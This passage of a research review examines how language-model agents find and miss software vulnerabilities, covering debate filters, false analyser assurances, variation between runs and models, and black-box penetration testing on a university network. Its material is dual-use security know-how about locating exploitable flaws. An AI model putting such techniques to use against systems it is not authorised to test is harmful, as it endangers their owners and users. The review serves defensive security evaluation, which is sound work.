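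Human reviewers also have trouble with rules that nobody has stated. In a discussion of software testing, Anthropic observes that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. But people miss violations of well-known rules too. The same project that tested the 21 bugs also found more than a hundred violations in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. One violation, which could give a local user extra privileges, had been there since 2020. The project also found that the Rust compiler had for more than seven years accepted a program that could read released memory, even though preventing this is one of Rust's central promises. The people who examined this code probably didn't check every case, and a model with a clear rule to prove could check them more thoroughly.

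Newer models are much better at blind review. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 15. Memory may account for part of the increase. Antipov reports that when each model was asked about the bugs without seeing any code, newer models remembered some of them. Even with this possible advantage, Mythos 5.2 found fewer bugs blind than the older Mythos 5 found when it knew the rule.

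### Filters that discard correct findings

Creed produced 310 findings on the 50 functions, or about eight for each known flaw it identified. Many systems filter out doubtful findings so that people have fewer to read. Liu and Böhme tested the filter from VulTrial, an existing system in which one agent reports possible vulnerabilities and three others debate and filter them. When Creed replaced the reporting agent, the number of findings per known flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the number of known flaws identified also fell, from 39 to 18.

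The study contains a second, less exact test of the same filter. VulTrial's original reporting agent works much like a simple prompt that tells the model to act as an expert in program analysis. That prompt on its own identified 27 flaws, while the full VulTrial system identified 21. The table also shows what happens if a person reads only the first one or two of Creed's findings for each function:

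| Method, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Known flaws identified, of 50 | Findings per flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt | 27 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial (similar prompt with filter) | 21 | 3.3 |
| Thinking mode | 34 | 11.3 |
| Creed | 39 | 7.9 |
| Creed with VulTrial's filter | 18 | 2.8 |
| Creed, first finding only | 23 | 2.2 |
| Creed, first two findings | 34 | 2.9 |

The filter performed worse than reading only Creed's first finding for each function, even though Creed doesn't rank its findings. Both approaches leave about 50 findings to read, but the first findings would have identified 23 flaws, five more than the filter. Reading the first two per function would have identified 34 flaws, with almost the same number of findings per flaw as the filter.

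Some of the discarded findings were probably real vulnerabilities that weren't on the list. Liu and Böhme checked Creed's first finding for every function and judged 37 of the 50 correct. Of these, 23 matched the known flaw and 14 described other vulnerabilities, 11 of which developers had already patched. In ten of the 13 false findings, the function would have been unsafe on its own, but other code prevented the problem. Agents can't easily settle such cases by debate if they can't see the other code.

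A debate also can't correct an error that all the agents share. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model checking another model's judgement tends to overlook the same unusual cases. If a flaw only appears in such a case, the checking model may dismiss a correct report.

VulTrial's filter removed about 260 of Creed's findings and lost 21 known flaws, or one flaw for every 12 findings removed. At that rate, the filter is worthwhile only if reading 12 reports is a greater burden than missing one flaw, which is not the case for a serious vulnerability.

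But every function in this test contained a known flaw, and most functions in real software don't. Creed produced about six findings per function. At the same rate, a program with 10,000 functions would yield about 62,000 findings, more than any security team could read. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and the problem is how to select findings without discarding so many correct ones.

An agent can instead run the program to see whether the reported flaw occurs. This gives better evidence than a debate, but it works only if the agent can build a test that triggers the flaw. An agent that discards everything it can't trigger will lose some real flaws. Nethermind's filter lowered recall on EVMbench by only seven points, which suggests that filtering can be less severe, though the two results come from different lists and models.

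People also filter reports, and Liu and Gao cite research showing that false alarms are a main reason developers ignore or abandon static analysers. A stronger model might judge doubtful findings better, but Liu and Böhme report the effect of adding the filter to Creed for only one model, Sonnet 4.6, so we can't tell from their study whether filtering causes newer models to miss fewer flaws.

### False assurances from other tools

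Many systems give a language model the output of a static analyser, which may warn about some operations and mark others as safe. Liu and Gao tested what happens when this output is wrong. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists a function's risky operations, such as array reads, and the protective checks that are present or missing for each. They then asked models to judge functions from PrimeVul, a collection of past vulnerabilities that includes each function before and after its repair.

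The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the notes. In a false assurance, they wrote that a missing check was present in a vulnerable function and cited a specific line, which the model could have read to discover the error. In a false alarm, they wrote that a repaired function lacked a check that it had. They compared both with true notes about the same operations, so any difference in results came from the accuracy of the notes. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of functions, using eleven model configurations from four vendors.

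False assurances caused many models to miss real vulnerabilities. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances. Detection fell by 19 percentage points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, by 14 for qwen3.7-flash and by 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly classified as safe from 67% to 79%, because the alarm led the model to look for the check and it usually found one.

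Detection rates can hide the effect in a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable, because a false alarm can't push it much further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

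Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero would mean models followed both kinds of false note equally. The researchers developed this measure on four configurations and recorded a prediction before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models' verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

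The models seem to accept false assurances mainly because they don't check them. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Difficulty may still play a part, because showing that a check is absent can take more work than finding one that exists. The model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the 57 repaired functions, and every false assurance in 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

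This is difficult to correct with instructions. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could have been chance. A separate request to check the notes before the audit worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on previously unused functions when the researchers showed the model which claims the code contradicted. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and not statistically significant.

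Even adding all of the analyser's true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, presenting the notes as a checklist reduced the number of pairs the model judged correctly from 11 to five or six. After working through the list, the model judged more functions safe. GPT-5.5, by contrast, did better on EVMbench when it had written audit instructions, some of which were also checklists. This may be because the EVMbench instructions covered what to look for across a whole project, while the notes covered only certain operations in one function. But the models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

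People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call automation bias. It includes both following an automated aid's wrong advice and missing problems the aid didn't flag. Liu and Gao cite a systematic review that found such errors among clinicians using decision-support software. A human auditor who skips a function because an analyser has passed it takes the same risk as the models in this experiment.

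There is no clear sign that newer models are less affected. The new models in the second test showed slightly more asymmetry than the first four, and Moonshot AI's kimi-k3 lost 19 points while its older kimi-k2.6 hardly changed. But the older model's stability was of little use, because it called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained. The study tested eleven configurations, all from Chinese vendors, so it doesn't cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The notes were invented, and Liu and Gao didn't measure how often real analysers give false assurances, so the results show how much damage such an assurance can do but not how many flaws agents miss because of one in practice.

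### Flaws spread across the code

Creed and the false-note experiment both gave the model a single function. In a real audit, the agent may have to connect code in several files to find a flaw. Luo and colleagues describe such a flaw in Little CMS, a widely used library for converting colours between formats that was included in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

The library stores the number of colour channels in an image in two places, and the two numbers must agree. When it sets up a conversion, a check compares them, except for one special format, which it accepts without a comparison. If the numbers differ, the library stores both and nothing visibly goes wrong. Later, code in another file relies on the wrong number and reads past the end of a small block of memory. An agent that reads the setup code sees a sensible check and concludes that it works.

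Agents that can run programs often fail to correct this kind of mistake because they run the code to confirm flaws they already suspect and never test the parts they have judged secure. In the Little CMS case, the agent would dismiss the flaw before testing it because it had drawn the wrong conclusion about the check.

Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur to test these conclusions. When its agent decides that code is secure, it must write the condition it relied on as an assertion, a line in the program that raises an alarm if the condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break the assertion. If it finds one, either the program has a vulnerability or the agent has misunderstood the code and must revise the condition. In Little CMS, an assertion that the two channel numbers agree could fail during setup, so the agent wouldn't need to foresee the later memory error and the fuzzer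 wouldn't need to reach it.

Across two benchmarks and two underlying models, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, the system that won DARPA's competition. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers had confirmed or fixed. The gains suggest that existing agents miss many findable flaws in code they have examined. But Code-Augur adds assertions, a fuzzer and its own way of organising the search, so its results don't isolate the effect of the distance between a flaw's parts. Isolating it would require varying only that distance while keeping the flaw the same, which neither Code-Augur's evaluation nor the smart contract studies did.

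The smart contract results fit the explanation, since the attacks that no agent managed usually involved several contracts. But flaws that cross several components may also be harder because they often depend on rules specific to the project.

Distance matters partly because an agent can examine only so much code, and it may stop well short of that limit, as the Airbnb agent sometimes did. An agent can also overlook an operation within a single function. In three of Creed's 11 misses, the model never identified the relevant operation, so it had no assumption to examine. Still, when Liu and Gao limited their notes to the operations that the repair had changed, accuracy rose by only four to six percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Knowing where to look probably matters less in a function of at most 150 lines than in a repository with thousands of files.

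Newer systems have made some progress on flaws that cross components, such as the two-module flaw that Xue and colleagues' system found in a live contest. According to Luo and colleagues, human experts also find such flaws difficult because they follow a few plausible paths through a program and overlook unusual cases. Developers of gpsd, an open-source project, spent four months fixing a series of related bugs. The conditions that Code-Augur had written into the code pointed to an incomplete fix and a common pattern behind the series.

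## How much do findings differ between runs and between models?

An agent that lacks information about a program's rules, or relies on a false assurance, may miss the same flaw every time. But agents also miss flaws by chance. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so in two runs with the same code and instructions it can open different files, investigate different possible flaws and produce different reports. One scan is therefore only a sample of what the model could have found. Scans with different models may differ even more.

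### The same model, run again

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. Each model ran three times on every combination of plugin and five prompts. For 95% of these combinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro either found the flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three. Claude Opus 4.6 was this consistent for 75% of combinations, and two Qwen models for 50%.

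A model's total can stay the same between runs even when its individual findings change. Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw in exactly 35% of cases in each of the three rounds, although half of its individual results changed between rounds. GPT-5.5's nearly equal totals in its three EVMbench runs therefore don't show that it found the same flaws each time. Consistency also isn't always a good sign, since Gemini was the most consistent model partly because it repeatedly missed the same flaws.

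In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), researchers ran each model twice and compared all the confirmed flaws. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. An average run found about 68% to 91% of the two runs' combined total.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran a system developed at IBM ten times under identical conditions. The system turns past vulnerability fixes into rules, searches the code for places where a rule might apply, and has a model judge each one. The ten runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A typical run produced 55% of the 243, three runs together produced 76%, and five produced 86%. The search returns the same places every time, so the differences probably came from the model's judgements. Each run produced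 an average of five or six findings that no other run did, so an eleventh run would probably have added about five more.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had each of five Claude configurations scan ten small JavaScript applications five times with the same prompt. The list of 44 known flaws came from Snyk Code, a static analyser sold by the security company Snyk, and the researchers acknowledge that treating the list as the truth would be circular.

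| Claude configuration | Unlisted findings | Of these, in only one scan | In all five scans | Listed flaws found | Of these, in all five scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium reasoning | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high reasoning | 6 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum reasoning | 36 | 17 | 6 | 35 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 60 | 37 | 5 | 36 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 54 | 25 | 5 | 36 | 29 |
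| Total | 161 | 80 | 22 | 158 | 134 |

Nearly half of the unlisted findings appeared in only one of five identical scans, while 85% of the listed flaws that a configuration found appeared in all five. The real difference is probably smaller, because the study counted repeats differently for the two groups. A listed flaw counted as found again if the model reported the same type of flaw anywhere in the application, but an unlisted finding had to name the same file and line. As a result, a single unlisted problem reported on neighbouring lines in two scans counted as two findings.

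A finding that recurs in every scan can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 scans reported that user input could alter a database query, but the function printed the query without running it. In another, all 25 scans reported a similar flaw that Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real.

Variation between runs also makes small differences between published scores hard to interpret. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% on a measure that combines precision and recall, below its predecessor's 26.8%. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, warned that the drop might be ordinary variation. In the two-run study, one change to the setup lowered GPT-5.5's result by 17 in the first run and raised it by 5 in the second. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking self hosted LLMs for offensive security*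 gives each model 100 attempts at a task because, over ten attempts, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes.

### The chance of finding a flaw in several runs

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw in one run. The probability that it misses the flaw is 1 − *p*. If this probability stays the same and the runs are independent, the model misses the flaw in all *k* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So:

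P(found at least once in *k* runs) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) provides unusually good numbers for this formula because it reports 100 runs of the same scan. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it. To test whether OpenAI's o3 could find the flaw too, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, explained what the component did, and told it to look for use-after-free flaws.

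The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that the code had no bug, and most of the rest produced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. These models are all long out of date, so the figures illustrate the effect of repeated runs but are not useful for judging current agents.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including the code for other commands, it found the known flaw in only one run out of 100. The table shows what repeated runs would achieve at each of these rates:

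| Chance of finding the flaw in one run | In 10 runs | In 28 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (o3, 3,300 lines) | 57% | 90% | 28 |
| 3% (Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines) | 26% | 57% | 76 |
| 1% (o3, 12,000 lines) | 10% | 25% | 230 |

These numbers are rough even for o3. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, so its true chance of finding it in a single run could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. A 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once could therefore require about 15 to 55 runs.

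Repeated runs also produce more reports to check. At the rate in the smaller test, 28 runs would produce about eight false alarms and two or three correct reports. In the larger test, Heelan estimated about 50 useless results for each useful one. Yet one of those runs found a similar flaw, previously unknown to Heelan, in the code for logging off. Some of o3's reports also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate, while others contained the same mistake.

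### When more runs don't help

The formula uses the probability of finding one particular flaw in a single run, but people usually know only an average over many flaws, such as a model's recall on a benchmark. Suppose a program has two flaws, and a model always finds one and never finds the other. Its average recall is 50%. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a 99.9% probability of finding each flaw in ten runs, but the model would still miss the second flaw every time.

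In general, the expected share of flaws that *k* runs all miss is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over the flaws. This is never smaller than the result of using the average chance:

Average of (1 − *p*)^*k* ≥ (1 − average *p*)^*k*

With more than one run, the formula is exact only if the model has the same chance of finding every flaw. In IBM's ten runs, a typical run contained 55% of all the findings, so the formula predicts 91% for three runs and 98% for five. The actual figures were 76% and 86%, and neither counts flaws that all ten runs missed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the same pattern in repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but average performance over many problems improves more slowly because the model's chance of solving some of them is tiny.

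Several runs of one model aren't independent evidence about a program, because the model's training, the instructions and the code stay the same while only the random choices change. If one of these constant factors caused the model to overlook a flaw in one run, it will probably do so again in the next. Copies of a model can also behave alike outside security work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model began writing a game at the same time, 18 of them chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code.

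Repeated runs still missed some flaws. One of the four WordPress plugins let a visitor store a script that would later run in other people's browsers. Neef and colleagues' six models produced 90 reports on this plugin, and none identified the flaw. In all five scans of Snyk's largest application, Opus 4.6 with high reasoning missed every listed flaw involving access to files outside the intended folder. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on two known flaws, and none fully identified either flaw in eight tries without very revealing hints.

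A model that misses a flaw in a few runs may still find it if run many more times. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026), an amateur benchmark, gave each model one run per flaw. One of the Gemma 4 models got extra attempts because its server kept crashing, and in one of them it found a hard flaw that only Opus had found before.

### Different models on the same code

A different model may find a flaw that repeated runs of the first model miss. When the company Vidoc tested models on a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

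The security company Echo compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three models worked with the same code, scaffold and validation process. They produced 446 findings, and removing duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no user could reach left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by just one of the models, 20 by two and one by all three.

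By these figures, the average model found about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. On average, two models shared about 8 of the 88 issues that either had found, or 9%. Two runs of the same model shared far more in the study described earlier, between 35% and 83%, which suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the differences between Echo's models. But the two studies used different code, and Mitchell doesn't say how many times each of Echo's models ran. A second run might have found some of the issues that only another model had reported.

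Models can also differ in how they judge a problem after noticing it. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 rated one issue as critical and Mythos rated it as high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low. Models may therefore report different findings partly because they disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a similarly small overlap between four models on two codebases. The models reported 53 categories of flaw in total, but only two appeared in all four models' results. These are categories of reported findings, so they don't show how many confirmed flaws the models shared.

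Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) found much more agreement. Semgrep ran five models five times each on one repository with 27 known flaws, all of which let a user reach another user's data because the program doesn't check who owns it. All five models found the same four flaws, some of them found another four, and none found the remaining 19. The best model found seven flaws over its five runs, and the other four models together added only one more.

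Part of the difference comes from how the lists of flaws were compiled. Semgrep started with known flaws and could count those that every model missed, while Echo's 121 issues included only what at least one model had found. But even among the eight flaws that Semgrep's models found, all five models found four. Semgrep tested only one kind of flaw in one repository, chosen because it was the hardest, which probably gave the models less room to differ.

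Different models can also miss the same vulnerabilities. The models Semgrep used found missing ownership checks in the code for downloading files, but overlooked them in the code for documents and prompts. Semgrep suggests that insecure file downloads are the standard example in tutorials. Models from different companies will tend to recognise the same examples if they are trained on similar tutorials.

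In Semgrep's test, repetition helped the less consistent models most. Kimi K2.7 found 16% of the flaws in an average scan and 26% in five scans combined, while GPT-5.5 found the same 15% in every scan. PentesterLab (2026) describes a larger test by the company Aikido, which used ten models and 32 recently disclosed flaws. Pooling three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

The best mix of models and runs depends partly on cost. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 cost about $22, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and Mythos $303. A team could run GLM-5.3 13 times for the price of one Mythos search, but GLM-5.3 was the least reliable of the three at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit, so more of its reports would probably need checking.

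The way agents divide up the work also changes what a single model finds. When Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 vulnerabilities. A group of 45 agents that could choose where to look and share what they learned found 266, using about four times as much text. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. About half of the group's findings were outside the areas that the separate agents had searched. This explains some of the difference, but not why the group missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found.

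A second company's scan can add many reports even after a project has fixed everything the first one found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes such a case in radare2, an open-source toolkit for analysing compiled programs. Early in 2026, the maintainer fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak had found. In October, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent another 372 reports, with test cases to reproduce the problems. The maintainer tested the reports and spotted no false positives. The project had also used static analysis and fuzzing for years.

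The two scans aren't a fair comparison of the companies, because they were months apart, both the models and the code had changed in between, and pancake doesn't say how many bugs Daybreak had reported. But the result shows that a project can fix everything on one scanner's list and still have hundreds of flaws, so an empty report from a repeat of the first scan would have offered little reassurance.

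Anthropic's list was incomplete too. When pancake used other agents to investigate the reports and search for similar mistakes, one report could lead to four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

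## What does an agent miss when it tests a system from outside?

Most of the agents described so far could read the source code of the program they were testing. To find a flaw in a black-box test, without the code, an agent has to reach the part of the program that contains it, trigger it, and recognise from the response that something has gone wrong. Its chance of finding a given flaw is the product of three chances:

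P(find) = P(reach) × P(trigger, once reached) × P(recognise, once triggered)

With an 80% chance of success at each of three steps, the agent would find the flaw about half the time (51%). Someone reading the code also has to recognise the flaw, but can go straight to the relevant file and read the condition that triggers it.

Studies from before language models found a large gap between reading a system's code and testing it from outside. In the most direct comparison, a person who read the code of nine small web applications found 71 flaws, while an automated scanner that tested them from outside found 39, including 20 that the person had missed. Recent tests of language model agents show some of the same blind spots. But these tests compare the agents with human penetration testers or with each other, so they don't measure how much the agents miss because they can't see the code.

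### Why some flaws are hard to see from outside

A scanner is a program that follows a site's links, sends test inputs through the forms it finds, and searches the responses for signs of a flaw. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) examined failures at each of these three steps. They built a realistic photo-sharing site, WackoPicko, planted 16 flaws in it and tested 11 scanners. Together the scanners found eight of the flaws, and no single scanner found more than six. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

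Each scanner ran in three modes. In the first, it had only the address of the site's front page. In the second, it also had a login. In the third, a person first visited every vulnerable page through the scanner, uploading a picture and applying a coupon. One flaw was behind a form made with Flash, then a common technology for interactive web pages. No scanner found it in the first two modes, but six found it after a person had visited the page.

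Even with this help, the scanners missed flaws reachable only through a series of actions. One required creating an account, another uploading a picture, and a third writing a comment and confirming its preview. A fourth flaw affected only logged-in administrators, and the scanners had no administrator password. Withholding the password is realistic, because a scanner that tries every function in an administrators' area could delete users' accounts.

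A scanner can also reach the vulnerable page without triggering the flaw. WackoPicko's guestbook accepted an entry only if the visitor filled in both a name and a comment. The scanners generally tested one field at a time, and some left the others blank. A scanner that left the name blank could not trigger the flaw in the comment field. Someone reading the code would see that the program requires both fields.

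Other flaws have effects that don't appear in the response. One of WackoPicko's forms passed the visitor's input to the operating system but never displayed the result. Only one scanner found this flaw, by detecting that the site took much longer than usual to respond. Another scanner guessed the administrator's password, "admin", and logged in. It didn't report the weak password, apparently because it hadn't detected that the login had succeeded.

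Permission flaws are hard to spot for a different reason. The response to a forbidden request can look completely normal. On WackoPicko, anyone could view any member's profile by changing a number in the page's address. To recognise this as a flaw, a tester has to know which pages the site's owners meant to be public, and none of the scanners tried to work that out. The site also let people open high-quality pictures without buying them, and let customers apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. No scanner found either flaw, and the free access to pictures was the only flaw the students missed.

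Doupé and colleagues say that such application-specific flaws are hard to identify without the source code. Someone reading the code may notice that most pages check who the user is and one page doesn't. But the code doesn't always show what the developer intended. The five models in Semgrep's test could read the code and still failed to find most of the missing ownership checks.

Language model agents should avoid some of the failures from 2010 because they can understand what to enter in a form, create an account, and guess that a coupon is supposed to work only once. However, they still can't see pages they don't know about or effects that don't appear in the response, and they have to guess at permissions that aren't explained on the site.

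### Code readers and scanners on the same programs

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) compared a manual code reviewer with a black-box scanner on nine versions of a small community site where members take a personality test and look for people to contact. A different professional team had built each version from the same specification, within 30 hours, for an earlier programming contest.

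Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes reading the code of each version and confirmed each suspected flaw by developing a working attack. The researchers then explored each site by hand to identify its pages for Burp Suite Professional, a leading commercial scanner at the time, and ran the scanner. They checked all of its reports and removed duplicates.

| Found by | All nine applications | Without one unusual application |
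|---|---|---|
| Code review only | 52 | 40 |
| Scanner only | 20 | 17 |
| Both | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 91 | 58 |

Of the 91 flaws found by either method, code review found 78% and the scanner found 43%. The two methods overlapped on 19 flaws, 18 of them in a single application that had no protection against visitors inserting scripts into its pages. In the other eight applications, the methods together found 58 flaws and overlapped on only one.

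Code review and the scanner also found different kinds of flaw. Finifter found 16 weaknesses that affected an entire application, such as insecure password storage, and the scanner found none of them. Seven of the nine applications stored passwords insecurely, which a visitor usually couldn't tell from the site's responses. Code review was also much better at finding flaws that let an attacker bypass permission checks or store scripts that the site later showed to other users. The scanner found more flaws where the site's response immediately showed an input's effect, including inputs that altered a database query.

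Of the 20 flaws that only the scanner found, eight were in framework code, the ready-made components the teams had built on, which Finifter hadn't reviewed. A scanner tests the whole running system, including components a reviewer may leave out. Another eight were most likely oversights, since Finifter had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same application. Finifter had found no similar flaw for the remaining four, and may have lacked the knowledge to spot them.

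The study was small, with one reviewer, one scanner and nine versions of the same application. It also changed two things at once, since the reviewer was a person with the code and the scanner was a program without it:

| | Tests the running system | Reads the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Penetration tester | Code reviewer |
| Program | Scanner | Static analyser |

A human penetration tester might have found many of the flaws that the scanner missed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reviewer's lead came from having the code and how much from human judgement.

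### What people find without the code

Two groups of researchers compared the other three methods in the table. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, tested three systems for storing medical records, which ranged from about 278,000 to 487,000 lines of code. The study extended a 2011 study by Austin and Williams that covered two of the systems.

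The researchers tried two kinds of manual penetration testing. In systematic testing, a person writes a list of test cases based on the system's security objectives and works through it. In exploratory testing, the person makes up the tests along the way. They also used an automated scanner and a static analyser, although the scanner worked only on the two web-based systems.

The methods found mostly different flaws, and none found every type. Static analysis found the most coding mistakes, while systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing login requirement. So a person testing from outside could find important flaws that a program with access to the code missed. The scanner found the most flaws per hour, but this figure counted only the time spent reviewing possible flaws, not setting up the tools.

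Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two scanners and three static analysers, and students in a graduate security course did some of the work. Static analysis again found the most flaws, but exploratory manual testing found more of the severe ones. Each method found flaws that the others missed.

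This time, manual testing found about as many flaws per hour as the automated tools, or more. The conflict with the earlier result may come from differences in the programs, the tools or how the researchers counted time. The conflict suggests that a method's efficiency depends heavily on the system under test.

There is some evidence that automated tools find more flaws when they have access to the code. Elder and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison by Antunes and Vieira in which static analysers found more flaws than scanners. Static analysis also found more flaws than penetration testing in the medical records systems. But a count of flaws can favour static analysers, which may report many minor mistakes that a penetration tester wouldn't bother to report.

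None of the studies of medical records systems included manual code review, so they can't confirm the 71 to 39 result. They do support the other finding, that the methods detect few of the same vulnerabilities. Finifter and Wagner recommend adding black-box testing whenever an organisation can afford code review, because the extra cost is small. They think black-box testing alone is reasonable for an organisation with less money.

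### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a much more realistic test of language model agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The target was a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Jones (2025) identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Ten professional penetration testers each received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and could work for up to ten hours in that time.

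The researchers tested six existing agent setups and a new scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the search and assigns tasks to others, which can work in parallel. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one with only GPT-5 and the other with a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

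The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) were valid. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only six were valid, and it ranked below five of the professionals. Three of the existing setups found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early. The other three stopped long before their time was up (Codex ran for 17 minutes).

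| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

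ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on how the researchers scored the findings. They gave points for both the severity of a flaw and the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. If they had only counted valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third, behind two professionals who each had 13.

The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. As in the live smart contract contest, an agent can therefore outperform most of the individuals and still find far fewer flaws than the group.

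### Flaws that people found and ARTEMIS missed

Lin and colleagues looked closely at four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed:

- A mail server let anyone send properly signed email without logging in.
- A web page let a visitor alter a database query and obtain users' passwords.
- A page for editing personal details let a user store a script that would run when somebody viewed the profile.
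- Several Windows machines could be controlled remotely through a web page that didn't ask for a password.

Eight of the ten professionals found the remote control flaw, so it wasn't especially obscure. It was difficult for ARTEMIS because the agent worked through text commands and couldn't operate a graphical interface. A person who opened the page in a browser would see a Windows desktop and could start using it. ARTEMIS instead searched the internet for known flaws in the remote control software, found two minor problems with its web settings, reported them and moved on without recognising the much more serious problem on the same machine.

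The same limitation caused false alarms. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a status code that means a request succeeded. The server had sent it back to the login page, which somebody using a browser would have noticed immediately.

Working without a browser also helped ARTEMIS find a flaw on an older server that every professional missed. Six of them had broken into a newer server through the same flaw in its management page, but the older server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page. The professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and found it.

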